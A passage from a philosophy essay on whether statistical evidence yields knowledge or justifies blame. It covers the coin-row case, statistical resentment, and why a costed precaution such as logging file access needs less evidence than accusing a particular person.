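If the odds are much more extreme, we may still be able to know that somebody will win. In *Knowing Against the Odds*, Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne imagine 1,000 fair coins in a row. Somebody will flip them one at a time and stop at the first head. We plausibly know that the last coin won't be flipped, because that would require the first 999 to all land tails. If so, we also know that at least one of those 999 will land heads, although nothing guarantees it.

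The same holds for coins that nearly always land tails, provided the row is long enough. If each coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads, at least one head is as certain in a row of about 692 million coins as in a row of 999 fair coins. If we replace each coin with a person and heads with a harmful act, the case is very close to the scale argument.

If we know that the last coin will stay unflipped but don't know this about the first, then some coin in the row is the earliest one that we know nobody will flip. We must then also know that the preceding coin won't land tails, because if it did, the next flip would happen. But for all we know, somebody will flip the preceding coin, and we know that it is fair. It seems impossible to know that a fair coin won't land tails unless we know that nobody will flip it.

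Dorr and colleagues accept this because if we denied that we know about the last coin, we would have to deny too much of our other knowledge. They give the example of a leaf on a maple tree that loses all its leaves every winter. In any given hour the leaf will probably stay on, yet we know it will be gone by February. If we can't know that one of 999 coins will land heads, it is hard to see how we can know that the leaf will fall.

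That is a good reason to think the scale argument can sometimes give us knowledge. But we know the bias of the coins because the example stipulates it, and we know about leaves from many earlier winters. If we aren't sure that p is high enough, a longer row doesn't remove that doubt.

The example also suggests why "somebody did it" is easier to believe than "John did it". The reasoning that John is guilty applies equally well to the ten people who paid, so we know it gives ten false results in this stadium. The claim that somebody in the stadium didn't pay doesn't have this problem. However, the problem returns when someone uses the scale argument many times. A person who uses it to believe that 100 different harmful acts occurred, each with a 95% probability, should expect to be wrong about five of them.

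### Suspecting particular people

Smith thinks that believing Joe is a thief because 99 of the 100 people were thieves would do him an injustice, even if we never mentioned the belief or acted on it. On Smith's view, we could justifiably believe that Joe is very likely a thief, but not that he is one. Buchak thinks that blame requires belief and that a high credence can't replace it. If there is an 80% chance that somebody did something wrong, we don't blame them 80% as much as we would if we believed they did it.

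In *Statistical Resentment*, Enoch and Spectre consider an office where almost everyone speaks ill of their colleagues behind their backs. It would be ridiculous to resent a particular colleague for this on the statistics alone, although a reliable account from someone who overheard that colleague could justify resentment. But they doubt that this is only because the resentment would wrong the colleague. If most of a group of philosophers were brave enough to criticize the powerful, it would be equally odd to praise one of them for bravery on that basis, and undeserved praise hardly wrongs anybody.

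One possibility is that statistics can support attitudes toward whoever fits a description, but not toward a particular person. This would help explain why existence claims are less troubling. If the scale argument shows that somebody is selling stolen medical records, we can be angry at whoever it is without suspecting anyone in particular.

We still shouldn't ignore statistics about people. A doctor diagnosing a patient, for example, would be negligent not to use them. Enoch and Spectre also point out that someone who wins the lottery can reasonably be surprised. Even if the odds didn't justify believing that the ticket would lose, they justified expecting it to.

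A steward at Cohen's event can expect the next person in line to have no ticket, and can ask to see one. Asking everyone accuses nobody and produces evidence about each person.

### A precaution needs less than an accusation

To decide whether to take a precaution, we need to know how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, but we don't need to believe that it is happening. Suppose a company with 200 employees thinks there is a 5% chance that one of them will sell customer data this year, which would cost the company $2 million. It can spend $20,000 on a system that records who opens which files and would prevent 80% of the loss:

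expected saving = 0.05 × $2,000,000 × 0.8 = $80,000

The system saves four times its cost on average, so the company should buy it. It would be worth buying at any probability above 1.25%.

The same 5% chance doesn't justify telling customers that an employee is selling their data, because that would be false 19 times out of 20. Accusing a particular employee is even less justified. If all 200 are equally likely to be the seller, the chance that a given employee is the seller is one in 4,000.

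Even at a much higher probability, the company should be careful about what it says. Thomson points out that a person who says "I know" invites others to rely on the claim. The more they would lose by relying on a false claim, compared with ignoring a true one, the surer the speaker has to be. If someone asks whether there is cold chicken in the refrigerator, it is enough to remember putting some there in the morning, unless a mistake would be terrible for them, in which case we should get up and look. A company that warns its customers can avoid the problem by telling them the probability.

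Comparing the harms of the two possible mistakes doesn't explain why we shouldn't punish John, though. Suppose that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go. Punishing someone then does less expected harm than letting them go whenever the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%, and John's is 99%.

Enoch and colleagues don't think that courts should refuse just because they lack knowledge. They argue that if you had to choose a legal system for your children, you should prefer the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if its verdicts less often amount to knowledge. Their own argument for refusing is about incentives, and is adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. If courts punish people because of how the rest of the crowd behaved, John can expect to lose whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of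 punishment gives him no reason to buy one instead of climbing the fence.

This argument also applies to some precautions. A ticket check at the gate treats everyone alike and gives John a reason to pay. But if the organizers turned away everyone from one town because most of its visitors had climbed in last time, an honest visitor from there would gain nothing by buying a ticket. In the company's case, recording everyone's access to files is like the ticket check, while dismissing a whole department because most data thieves come from such departments would be like turning away the town.
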